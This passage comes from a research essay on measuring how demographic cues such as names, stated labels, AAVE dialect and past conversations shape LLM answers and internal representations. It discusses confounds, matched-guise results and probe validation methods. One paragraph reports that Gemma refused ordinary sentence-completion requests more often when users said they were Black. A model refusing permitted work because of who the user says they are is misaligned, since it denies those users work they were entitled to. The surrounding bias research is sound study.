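The figures are low despite instructions that told the model most of the prompts contained demographic cues and asked for a best guess even when the signal was weak. Llama and OLMo also classified nearly every prompt without a cue as coming from a White user, so a cue had to overcome that default.

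When asked directly, OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it answered dialect prompts differently from standard English ones, with ratios from 0.92 to 1.08. Tonneau and colleagues take this as evidence that wording can change an answer without any inference about race. They may well be right, but a model's answer to a direct question doesn't reliably show what it has encoded. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Gemma never named a user's socioeconomic status by the end of the conversation, although a probe could detect it almost every time.

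### What else the cue brings with it

The other explanation is that cues change the text in ways unrelated to race. Tonneau and colleagues measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade needed to read a text:

> grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Prompts without a cue averaged a grade of 6.1. Dialect lowered this by 0.7, but names raised it by 1.1 to 1.3, stated labels by 1.6, and past conversations by 4.5 to 5.1. The kind of cue explained 45% of the variation in grade. Past conversations also lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182–288 and made its tone much more positive, largely because they include the chatbot's replies.

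They then used a regression to compare the two explanations:

> answer = α(prompt) + β × inferred race + γ × cued race + δ × grade + error

Here *inferred race* is the model's own classification of the user and *cued race* is the one the researchers intended. Each base prompt has its own constant α, so the regression compares different versions of the same question. Some of the coefficients, in percentage points or dollars, are:

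| Model and task | Inferred Black | Cued Black | One grade higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, healthcare | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| OLMo 2, legal | +4.8 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.2, healthcare | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, salary | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo 2, salary | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2, salary | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

Reading grade was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of model and task. On these estimates, a past conversation that raises the grade by five would make OLMo about 18 percentage points more likely to give a favourable legal answer. Inferred race was significant in seven combinations, and in those it always had a larger coefficient than cued race. The answers are therefore more closely associated with the race the model inferred than with the race the researchers meant to cue.

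The regression can't show that a model's inference about the user's race, or the difficulty of the text it read, changed its answers, because the experiment didn't vary either one separately from the cue. Nearly all of OLMo's "Black" classifications come from stated labels, so its coefficient for inferred race mostly compares prompts that contain a label with prompts that don't. Past conversations have the highest reading grades, so the coefficient for reading grade also reflects their length, tone and subject matter.

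The coefficients also depend on what else is in the regression. For OLMo's legal advice, the coefficient for inferred race is −1.5 points on its own and −1.7 with cued race included, but +4.8 once reading grade is added. For Llama's legal advice, adding length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness reduces the coefficient for inferred race from 4.1 points to 0.4. The regressions for Llama also explain less than 5% of the variation in its answers. A stronger test would keep the same stated label and rewrite the rest of the prompt at several reading grades.

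### Names signal class as well as race

Cues can differ in ways that reading grade doesn't measure. Names are all about the same length, but a name may suggest an upbringing as well as a race. Gaddis (2017) studied this in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* for audits of discrimination, in which researchers send out job or housing applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In New York birth records, 91.8% of children named DaQuan and 92.1% of those named Jabari have Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris' mothers.

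Names that signal different classes can also differ in how strongly they signal race, even if they match on race in the birth records. Gaddis also surveyed 7,881 people about the race they associated with various names, and they were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was common among highly educated Black mothers. For example, they were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. A crossed design meant to separate race from class could compare DaQuan with Jabari, and two White-associated names with the same difference in mothers' education, but the comparison between DaQuan and Jabari might not hold perceived race fixed.

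In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues asked over 11,000 people about the education, income or class they associated with names. Respondents thought people with Black-associated names had less education and lower incomes than people with White-associated names. In one experiment, respondents placed people with Black-associated names in a lower class even when the question stated the person's highest qualification, though the gap was much smaller when that was an Ivy League degree. Adding a user's education to a prompt might therefore reduce the class signal in a name without removing it.

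Both studies surveyed people. Language models learn from text that people write, but they may not make the same associations. Choosing highly distinctive names could make the problem worse. Tonneau and colleagues used the 50 names most strongly associated with each group, but according to Gaddis, only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 have a name more common among Black mothers than White ones. A direction derived from highly distinctive names may partly represent the backgrounds of the people who have them.

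### Real conversations before a fixed question

Past conversations seem to avoid this problem, because the cue is whatever real users wrote. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations before a fixed set of questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. The questions covered health, law, salaries, government benefits and politics. They then tested whether the answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B varied with the attributes participants had reported.

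For some kinds of advice, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. The models also recommended lower salaries to non-White users, although the largest average difference was a little over $400. For the medical and legal tasks, Kearney and colleagues selected the questions on which each model was least certain, so answers to typical questions would probably depend less on the user's identity. All the questions also follow the same conversations, so a few conversations that happen to make a model more cautious can change its answers to dozens of questions. Differences on those questions are therefore not independent evidence of an effect.

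The design does not hold the topic fixed, so the effects that the title attributes to how people talk may come partly from what they talk about. Everyone asks the same final question, but the conversation before it can be about anything. The statistical model controls only for whether participants were told to discuss values, something controversial or whatever they liked. Of two people told to discuss values, one might talk about religion and the other about animal welfare. Kearney and colleagues note that they did not analyse which features of the conversations affected the answers, and that some users may have stated their identity outright.

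Tonneau and colleagues drew conversations from two sources, which allows a partial check on whether topic matters. Their sets from the Community Alignment Dataset share an opening prompt, while those from PRISM match only in structure. The shifts from the two datasets correlated at 0.92. This might suggest that matching the topic makes little difference, but both kinds of cue add a long, friendly exchange before the question, and averaging over many conversations hides the effect of any one topic.

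The samples are also small. Each dataset supplied 50 sets of four, or 100 conversations with Black users and 100 with White users, which the researchers reused for every question. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Gemma's average salary recommendations for two PRISM users on different topics were about $1,680 apart. If recommendations are roughly normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about $1,500. The difference between the averages of two random groups of 100 would then have a standard error of

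> 1,500 × √(2/100) ≈ $210

Two groups with no real difference could easily end up $200 apart by chance, and occasionally $400. Shared opening prompts remove some of the accidental difference in topic, but matching the number of turns does not.

Neplenbroek and colleagues added measures of emotion, sentiment, politeness and concreteness to reading ease, calculated separately for the users' messages and the chatbots' replies. They also assigned each conversation one topic based on its opening message. Topic predicted the advice better than the users' attributes did, and generally better than emotion did. On the Community Alignment conversations, their regression explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, which were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after ones about budgets or job searches. The same topic can also have opposite effects on different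 models. Conversations about abortion led Gemma to give users more favourable legal answers and Qwen to give less favourable ones.

Differences between demographic groups were usually far smaller than differences between conversations. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the two most distant groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000.

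Studies of age have reached opposite conclusions. Kearney and colleagues found that models recommended lower salaries to older users and were less likely to send them to a doctor. Weeber and colleagues used questions from the same benchmark but stated the user's age, and found that older users were recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher and were over ten percentage points more likely to be told to seek medical attention. Neplenbroek and colleagues used PRISM conversations, as Kearney and colleagues had, and found slightly lower salaries for younger users. The three studies tested different models, so the cue may not explain all the disagreement, but stating a user's age is clearly not equivalent to supplying a conversation with an older person.

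### A direction derived from one cue

Disagreement between answers does not prove that the cues produce different user representations. A name and a label could change the activations in the same way, while the rest of the text in each cue changes the answer through some other route. Two cues could also lead to the same answer through unrelated changes in the activations. But if we derive a direction for race from a single cue, we face the same mixture of identity and everything else. For cue *k*, the average difference between activations for Black and White users is

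> v(k) = r + c(k)

where *r* is the part that all cues to race share and *c(k)* is specific to that cue. For names, *c* might include class. For past conversations, it might include topic. If the researcher compares a cue with no cue at all, the difference also contains the effect of the cue's form, which the correlations suggest can be far larger than the effect of the group.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If *r* and *c(k)* are equally long and at right angles, the direction from one cue has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with *r*. Averaging the directions from four such cues raises it to 0.89 if their *c(k)* are also at right angles to each other. But averaging can't remove anything that the cues share. If names, dialect and past conversations all suggest that Black users are poorer, class remains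 in the average direction and looks like part of race.

A researcher could also derive the direction from stated labels and test it on the same requests with names instead. Success would be good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on the wording of the label. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the direction might represent the word "Black", or the model might not have inferred the users' race from their names. Even with the list of names that signalled race most strongly, GPT-5.2 classified only 36% of the intended Black users as Black.

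## Is dialect evidence about the user or an unwanted difference in the text?

A stored note can give a model the user's name without changing the request, but writing the request in a dialect changes its words and grammar. If a probe for race responds to a message in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the activations may encode that the user is probably Black, or they may only reflect unusual grammar.

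### One message in two versions

> Standard: "My tomato plants are dying because my brother usually forgets to water them."
>
> AAVE: "My tomato plants dying cus my brother be forgettin to water them."

The second version drops "are", as AAVE allows in the present tense. "Because" becomes "cus", a spelling that speakers of standard English also use in text messages. "Usually forgets" becomes "be forgettin", where "be" marks a habit and so replaces "usually". The missing "g" is a feature of AAVE but also occurs in many other kinds of informal writing. A tokenizer may split the rarer spelling into more tokens.

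Together, these changes shorten the message from 13 words and 23 syllables to 12 words and 19 syllables, and lower its Flesch–Kincaid grade from 10.4 to 7.8. A probe could separate the two versions by length, spelling, formality or reading difficulty without any information about race.

The meaning stays the same only if the translator knows the dialect. Someone unfamiliar with the habitual "be" might translate "be forgettin" as "is forgetting", which describes what the brother is doing now instead of what he usually does.

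### Matched guise probing

Since about 1960, sociolinguists have studied reactions to dialect with the *matched guise* technique. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' traits. If the same person makes both recordings, the voice stays the same. Recordings by different speakers sound more natural, but the voices then differ along with the dialect.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this technique to language models. They put a text into an unfinished sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For pairs of texts with the same meaning, the association between a word *x* and AAVE is

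> q(x) = average of log [p(x | AAVE text) / p(x | standard text)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the AAVE text and 0.01 after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the word more with AAVE.

The *meaning-matched* setting pairs 2,019 tweets in AAVE with their translations into standard English. The content is the same, so any difference in the results must come from the wording. The *unmatched* setting uses unrelated tweets in each dialect, which may also differ in topic. This is closer to ordinary life, where people who speak differently often talk about different things.

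The study covered 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAVE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAVE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers to death. They also tended to associate AAVE with less prestigious jobs, but this association explained only 19% of the variation in prestige.

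Hofmann and colleagues combined the two settings because the results mostly pointed the same way. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), also gives them separately:

| Decision | Matched meaning: AAVE / standard | Gap | Unmatched: AAVE / standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 67.6% / 59.1% | 8.5 | 70.9% / 68.2% | 2.7 |
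| Death sentence | 27.3% / 24.3% | 3.0 | 28.4% / 19.9% | 8.5 |
| Low IQ | 65.2% / 60.5% | 4.7 | 70.7% / 59.9% | 10.8 |

AAVE speakers do worse in every row. When the tweets match in meaning, the gap in convictions is three times as large, and the gap in death sentences is almost two thirds smaller. We can't attribute these differences to topic alone, because the two settings use different collections of tweets. Even the standard English tweets led to different conviction rates in the two settings, 59.1% and 68.2%.

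The models were also judging a quoted speaker, who might not be the user. A model could associate AAVE with being "lazy" when describing someone else without representing its own user at all. In Tonneau and colleagues' later study, where the users themselves wrote in AAVE, the dialect made favourable answers more likely on some tasks and less likely on others.

### Would any unusual text have the same effect?

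Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to AAVE in particular. They defined *stereotype strength* as the average association with AAVE for adjectives that made up the stereotype of African Americans in a 1933 survey, minus the average for the other adjectives. A value of zero means that, on average, the models associate both groups of adjectives equally with AAVE.

They first measured eight features of AAVE one at a time in very short texts. The habitual "be" had the largest effect (0.111), followed by "finna", meaning "about to" (0.070). Writing "-in" for "-ing" had less effect (0.049), and leaving the "s" off "she sings" had almost none (0.013). So the "be" in the tomato message probably matters more than the missing "g".

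They then replaced AAVE with other kinds of non-standard English. The table shows separate experiments on tweets, stories and short phrases, so values are comparable only within each group.

| Material | Text compared with standard English | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | AAVE | 0.097 |
| Tweets | Random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories | AAVE | 0.029 |
| Stories | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
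| Stories | Indian English | 0.006 |
| Short phrases | "finna" | 0.070 |
| Short phrases | "fixin to", a Southern equivalent | 0.033 |
| Short phrases | "he am going", not a feature of AAVE | −0.005 |

The random errors made the tweets much harder for the models to predict than AAVE did, but had only half of AAVE's effect. Hofmann and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models do not simply penalize every departure from standard English. Half is still a large effect for random mistakes, though, and they point out that random errors sometimes reproduce features of AAVE, for example by deleting "is". A control that changes only letters inside words would mostly avoid this overlap.

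The comparison between dialects is weaker. Across all models, Indian English had no reliable effect, but in RoBERTa it had almost the same effect as AAVE (0.046 against 0.053). T5 showed no reliable effect even for AAVE. The AAVE stories may also contain more non-standard features than the others, which would strengthen their effect. In another test, stereotype strength was 0.069 for sentences with at least three AAVE features and 0.029 for sentences with one.

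It also isn't clear that the models were inferring race. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most with AAVE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy", which are also stereotypes of poor or uneducated people. "Musical" and "religious", which belonged to the 1933 stereotype of African Americans, were not among them. The occupations are better evidence that the models were inferring race, because they associated AAVE with singers, musicians and comedians, which matches a common stereotype of African Americans and is hard to explain by class alone.

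### Stated profiles and dialect in the same study

Haq and Saldías compared dialect with stated profiles in *Dialect vs Demographics*, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models completed the same 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia under six conditions. In three, the user wrote in standard English and said he was Black, White or Singaporean. In the other three, he gave no profile and wrote the instruction in AAVE, Singlish (an informal English spoken in Singapore) or standard English. Dialect appeared only in the instruction, never in the sentence openings.

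Gemma refused more often when users said they were Black than when they said they were White, but rarely refused when the instruction was in a dialect. Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words but not to dialect.

Their comparison changes more than the cue, though, because the stated profiles also give the user's gender and occupation, while the dialect conditions have no profile. Standard English without a profile is a better baseline for dialect, although it leaves out the request for help that the other five conditions contain. Almost all refusals were indirect, such as asking for the full prompt. The AAVE condition had 116 of these, compared with 95 for the baseline and 630 for users who said they were Black. AAVE therefore did not reduce refusals relative to the baseline, although Singlish did. Most of the difference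 between stating a Black identity and writing in AAVE seems to come from leaving out the profile.

The design crosses each condition with each topic, but it does not cross stated race with dialect. No user writes in AAVE and also says he is Black or White. Those conditions would show whether dialect still has an effect once the user has stated his race. The design also uses only one wording of the instruction for each dialect, so the results may not hold for the dialect as a whole.

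### Who writes the dialect?

VALUE, the Python library that Hofmann and colleagues used to vary the number of dialect features in a sentence, applies grammatical rules to replace standard English constructions with their AAVE equivalents, so researchers know exactly what changed. But it leaves most of the vocabulary alone. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to the Brown Corpus, a collection of published American prose, which produces AAVE grammar in sentences that few people would write in a chat. Applying every rule wherever it fits can also exaggerate the cue by putting more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would use.

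A language model can change vocabulary and spelling as well, but it may change the meaning. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano for their translations and had a native speaker of AAVE review them. One of their examples turns "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" into "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". In AAVE, "done" usually marks something as completed, so the second version could suggest that the weight loss has stopped, which matters when the user is asking whether to see a doctor. Testing GPT-5.2 on a dialect written by a closely related model is also somewhat circular.

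Models may have seen little authentic AAVE in training. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that African American language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. They wrote their dialect instructions with help from a model and checked them against linguistic guidelines. Even so, they explain their use of the Singlish particle "lah", but the instruction they print contains a different particle, "leh".

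Haq and Saldías acknowledge that native speakers would be the best source of dialect text, but they chose not to recruit any because people who write freely also vary their phrasing, which could make a request easier or harder. Asking native speakers to edit a fixed request, and others to check the result, would limit this variation.

Hofmann and colleagues' matched pairs start from real AAVE tweets, so the dialect is authentic. The standard English versions are translations and may be tidier than ordinary tweets. In one pair, "cus" became "because", although a speaker of standard English might well have tweeted "cus". Part of the measured difference between dialects could therefore come from comparing casual writing with careful writing.

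### Separating identity from form

We can separate some of these differences by writing several versions of the same message:

| Version | Message | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | My tomato plants are dying because my brother usually forgets to water them. | 10.4 |
| AAVE | My tomato plants dying cus my brother be forgettin to water them. | 7.8 |
| Informal standard | My tomato plants are dying cus my brother keeps forgetting to water em. | 7.6 |
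| Appalachian | My tomato plants is dying because my brother don't hardly water them. | 7.8 |
| Typos | My tomato plants are dyign becuase my brother usualy forgets to water them. | 10.4 |

The version with typos tests for a response to spelling mistakes. The informal version has the same "cus" and almost the same reading grade as the AAVE version, but its grammar is standard. The Appalachian version has non-standard grammar and exactly as many words and syllables as the AAVE version. A real dataset would need many such messages, checked by native speakers of each dialect.

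Suppose we train a probe for race on stated labels and apply it to these messages, reading the activations at a final phrase that all the versions share. If the probe's output shifts towards "Black" by the same amount for every non-standard version, the probe is probably responding to non-standard writing in general. A shift for AAVE alone would be better evidence of an inference about race. The AAVE version might also shift the output twice as far as the typos do, following the pattern in Hofmann and colleagues' tests. Part of the effect could then come from form and part from identity, but we couldn't isolate the identity part by subtracting the typo shift, because a model may process mistakes and dialect differently.

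Each of these controls also carries information about the user's identity. Appalachian English may suggest a poor White user from a rural area, so comparing it with AAVE compares two groups of people. Typos could suggest haste, little schooling or a second language. Using several controls helps because their associations differ.

Another comparison keeps the dialect but attributes it to someone else:

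> "My neighbour texted me, 'My tomato plants dying cus my brother be forgettin to water them.' What should she do?"

The conversation still contains the full AAVE message, but now the user's neighbour wrote it. If the probe for the *user's* race shifts as much as it did when the user wrote the message, it is probably detecting the dialect wherever it occurs. A smaller shift would be harder to interpret, because neighbours often have similar backgrounds and a model might reasonably infer something about the user from her neighbour.

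Researchers could also cross dialect with stated race, so that Black and White users each write in both AAVE and standard English. If the probe represents the user's race, its output should depend largely on the race the user states. If AAVE still moves the output towards "Black" when the user has said he is White, either the probe is at least partly detecting the dialect itself, or the model is giving the dialect more weight than the user's statement. As with the 19-year-old who asks about a pension, we would need to examine the model's answers to distinguish these two explanations.

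### Does race remain the same without its style?

All these comparisons treat race and style as separable, as causal studies of discrimination usually do. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), to decide whether race caused someone to be treated worse, we must ask what would have happened had "their race and only their race" been different. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes how the computer scientist Judea Pearl found support for this idea in an American employment case. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

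On this view, dialect should also stay the same. If a Black user writes in AAVE and a White user writes in standard English, a difference in the answers they receive could come from grammar, so the researcher should remove the difference in style before attributing anything to race.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects this account of discrimination. She argues that discrimination is a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. In her view, comparing otherwise identical people isn't enough to identify discrimination. We also need an account of the social meanings and practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) makes a similar criticism of machine learning, objecting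 to the idea that race can change while everything related to it stays the same, because this reduces race to something like skin type.

Applied to dialect, the criticism is that removing AAVE from a Black user's message changes the user into a Black person who writes in standard English, rather than just removing noise. A study of such users may miss how a model treats people who write in AAVE. Hofmann and colleagues' results for GPT-4 are good evidence for this concern. When the prompt named Black people, the five words GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant", but the five it associated most strongly with AAVE were all negative, including "suspicious" and "ignorant". A study that used only identity labels would have missed the negative associations.

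Someone who treats style as a confound can reply that speaking AAVE and being Black are different things. Tonneau and colleagues note that many Black people do not speak AAVE and some of its speakers are not Black. If every response to AAVE counted as a response to race, any probe that detected the word "finna" would count as a race probe, and no experiment could show otherwise. The results for GPT-4 would also make sense if the model associated AAVE with little education and made no inference about race. To test this, we have to vary dialect and race separately.

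The critics also reply that Standard English is not neutral, since Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 classified nearly every user without a cue as White. Removing the signs of AAVE from a Black user's message therefore makes it resemble the messages that these models already attribute to White users. A researcher may have good reasons to make that change, but should describe it as replacing one way of writing with another.

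One possible compromise is to study *perceived* race, which is how most causal research defines the effect of race, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024). This seems to suit language models, since the text is their only information about the user. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether an effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination. The distinction matters for OLMo 2, because AAVE changed its answers without making it classify users as Black. If only perceived race counts, that change is not an effect of race, although it would affect mostly Black users.

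Analyzing *path-specific effects* is another compromise. Researchers draw a diagram of how race affects an outcome, both directly and through attributes such as dialect, and decide which routes are fair. Phenomenal World (2019) suggests that this method might in theory meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge. Researchers studying chatbots could then count a difference caused by AAVE as unfair without claiming that the model had inferred anyone's race. But they can't determine from the data which routes are fair, so they still need the kind of moral theory that Kohler-Hausmann asks for.

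Style is a confound for someone looking for a user representation, because a direction that only detects AAVE grammar does not represent race. Kohler-Hausmann's argument has less force here, because we can describe what a model's activations contain without deciding whether anyone has been wronged. But her argument is still a reason not to assume that the resulting direction captures everything that race means.

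An audit of how a system treats Black users needs to measure the total effect, so it should leave in the dialect and often the topics that go with it. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of software that screens job applicants by reading their social media posts. Two applicants will rarely have posted the same thought in different dialects, so an audit based only on matched pairs could miss much of the disadvantage one of them faces. If the audit finds a gap, matched pairs can help show how much of it comes from the dialect itself.

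## How can leakage be detected and reduced?

A user attribute can reach the model only through words, so a text classifier can find it too. In the sixty-message dataset, the classifier only needs to detect "19" or "70". As long as the same cues appear in training and in testing, careful writing will not lower the text-only floor to chance.

A text classifier's baseline accuracy can fall to chance if the cue changes between training and testing. Suppose we train a race probe and a text classifier on notes such as "User is a Black man" and test both on notes such as "User name is Tyrone". The classifier relies on the words "Black" and "White", which don't appear in the test notes. If the probe still works, it must be using something other than the wording of the label.

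### Training on one cue and testing on another

Garg ran this kind of test on a different property. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to detect whether a statement is true from the activations of two Llama-2 models. Garg trained text classifiers on the same statements and compared how well the probes and the classifiers carried over to new kinds of statement:

| Trained on | Tested on | Text classifier | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
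|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Within either set of number comparisons, a text classifier scores 0.97 or more because the wording reveals the answer. The same wording cues don't help on translations, yet the probes are right 97% of the time.

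In the last row, the text classifier is wrong every time. It can learn that statements beginning with "ninety is larger than" tend to be true, but statements beginning with "ninety is smaller than" tend to be false. The 13B model's probe makes nearly the same mistake, so it had probably learned something about the numbers instead of truth. A score far below chance is as informative as one far above it, because the probe must be tracking something that has reversed.

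For a race probe trained on labels and tested on names, the possible results are:

| Probe | Text classifier | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Chance | The activations contain something that labels and names share, beyond their wording |
| Above chance | Equally far above chance | Labels and names share some wording, so the test says little about the model |
| Chance | Chance | The probe detects the words of the label, or the model infers nothing from the names |
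| Below chance | Below chance | A surface feature goes with one group in training and with the other in the test |

The result in the first row would be the best evidence for a user representation, but it would not be conclusive. A word counter has no information about what names mean, so it is easy to outperform. The model's vector for "Tyrone" may resemble its vector for "Black" even before the first layer of attention, because the two words occur in similar texts. A stricter comparison would test a classifier of these initial vectors on the same transfer. Garg describes a related method, *conditional probing*, which measures what a later layer adds to the initial vectors.

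Even a probe that beats both classifiers may be detecting social class, which labels and names can both suggest. It may also respond to any name in the conversation, including a neighbour's. Neplenbroek and colleagues' race probe for Gemma has a similar weakness. It may have responded to miso soup rather than to the user, even though a word-count classifier trained on their introductions would have learned nothing about that food.

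A probe can transfer successfully and still have low accuracy. Suppose the probe classifies a user as Black if the score is above 0. The labels score −5 for White and 5 for Black, but White-associated names score 1 and Black-associated names score 3. The probe then classifies everyone with these names as Black and is right half the time, although it ranks the two groups perfectly. The *AUROC* avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. It is 1 in this example, and guessing would give 0.5.

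### Checks on the text

Checking the text before running the model makes sense because it takes little effort and the text is still easy to change. Tonneau and colleagues recommend a *cue audit*, which examines how strongly a cue suggests the intended group, what linguistic features come with it and what other social attributes it might convey.

The first step is a balance table, which gives the average length, reading grade, sentiment and mix of topics for each group of users. It would reveal differences like the one in the car loan example, where the courteous 70-year-old writes 26 words at a reading grade of 4.5 and the 19-year-old asks the same thing in 15 words at a grade of 0.7. The size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance, since almost any difference is significant in a dataset of a million prompts.

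A balance table can miss combinations of features that reveal the user's group. Suppose half of the older users write short, polite messages and half write long, blunt ones, while the younger users are split evenly between short, blunt messages and long, polite ones. Average length and politeness are the same for both age groups, but the two features together always reveal the user's age group.

A text classifier can catch such combinations if we first delete the cue, such as "I am 70 years old" and its counterparts. We train the classifier on the rest of each message and test it on requests it has not seen. Its accuracy should be at chance, unlike the ordinary floor. If it still predicts the user's age better than chance, something outside the cue has leaked. This check can't detect other information the cue itself carries, such as the social class that a name suggests, and it doesn't work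 for dialect, which has no separate cue to delete.

The next step is to check that the model detects the cue. Researchers who send out fictitious job applications first test the applicants' names on people, and the equivalent here is to ask the model who the user is. Asking in a separate copy of the conversation keeps the question from affecting the activations under study. Without this check, a cue that is too weak could be mistaken for evidence that the model treats everyone the same. Models recognize the user from nearly every stated label but from almost no past conversations. But a model may encode an attribute without reporting it, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely before discarding the cue.

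A *placebo cue* has the same form as the real one but carries no information about the attribute:

> "I am 70 years old. Should I take a fixed-rate loan to buy a used car?"
>
> "I live at number 70. Should I take a fixed-rate loan to buy a used car?"

A placebo edit makes a similar change to the text without changing the user attribute being studied. For example, if one pair of conversations changes the user's age from 70 to 19, a placebo pair could change a house number from 70 to 19. If changing the age moves the probe's output by 1.0 and changing the house number moves it by 0.8, the probe is mostly responding to the numerals. If the house number has no effect, we can rule out the explanation that the probe has only learned to tell 19 from 70. For names, a placebo could be a stored note of the same length about the user's favourite colour. Comparing it with no note at all measures the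 effect of having a note. A placebo can't reveal leakage from anything that accompanies only the real cue. For example, a probe that detects retirement instead of age would pass the house number test, because house numbers don't suggest retirement.

### Checks on the probe

The remaining checks use the activations. Testing a probe on held-out topics and templates shows whether it depends on particular subjects or phrasings, but not whether it depends on a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, such as courtesy in every message from an older user. Text from a different generator may lack that pattern, but it will probably contain the same stereotypes. Testing on a new kind of cue is hardest, because the words that identify the user are replaced.

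The sets of three texts used in authorship research make the topic misleading, because the two texts from the same conversation have different authors. We can do the same for users by testing an age probe only on 19-year-olds who ask about pensions and 70-year-olds who ask about student loans. A probe that only detects talk of pensions would be right half the time on a balanced dataset, like a probe that has learned nothing, but wrong every time on this test. A probe that depends only on the user's stated age should do as well here as on the balanced dataset. Its accuracy might still fall if the model assigns a low probability to a 19-year-old asking about a pension, and the test can't distinguish that from a fault in the probe.

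People in the same conversation also don't always discuss the same topic. In a discussion of football, one person may be talking about a transfer and another about ticket prices.

Another check is to shuffle the labels within pairs. For each pair, we toss a coin to decide which message to call "older", then train and test the probe as before. Every topic still has as many "older" messages as "younger" ones, but the labels no longer depend on the user's age, so the probe should be right about half the time.

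If a probe trained on shuffled labels does better than chance on the test set, the procedure is at fault. Near-copies of the training messages may have ended up in the test set, or the researcher may have picked the best of many results. Suppose a useless probe is used to identify the older user's message in each of 40 held-out pairs. Its accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/40), or 0.08. If we try 32 layers and their errors are independent, the best layer will be right about 66% of the time by luck. Shuffling the labels many times and picking the best layer each time shows how accurate the best layer can be by chance. This test can't detect whether the older users were also written as more courteous, because shuffling breaks the label's link to courtesy as well as its link to age.

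### Control tasks

Shuffled labels are random for each pair, so they contain no pattern for a probe to learn. A *control task* also assigns labels at random but keeps them consistent, so a probe can succeed by memorising them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. Using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, they compared probe accuracy on these random tags with accuracy on the real ones. They call the difference *selectivity*.

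| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar scores on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about grammar.

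Selectivity can also rank a model's layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had the higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe predict both real and random tags.

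We could build a control task for users by giving each first name a random label, A or B, that stays the same in every message. If a probe trained on 200 names can label the same names in new requests, it can memorise names, so a high score for race on those names would be weak evidence that the model represents race. Testing the race probe on names it wasn't trained on removes this problem. A control task needs many different cues, because with only two, such as the ages 19 and 70, random labels either leave the task unchanged or swap the labels of the two groups.

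Critics have questioned what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is unlike language because "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best solution is to memorise the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may only mean that the activations preserve individual words well.

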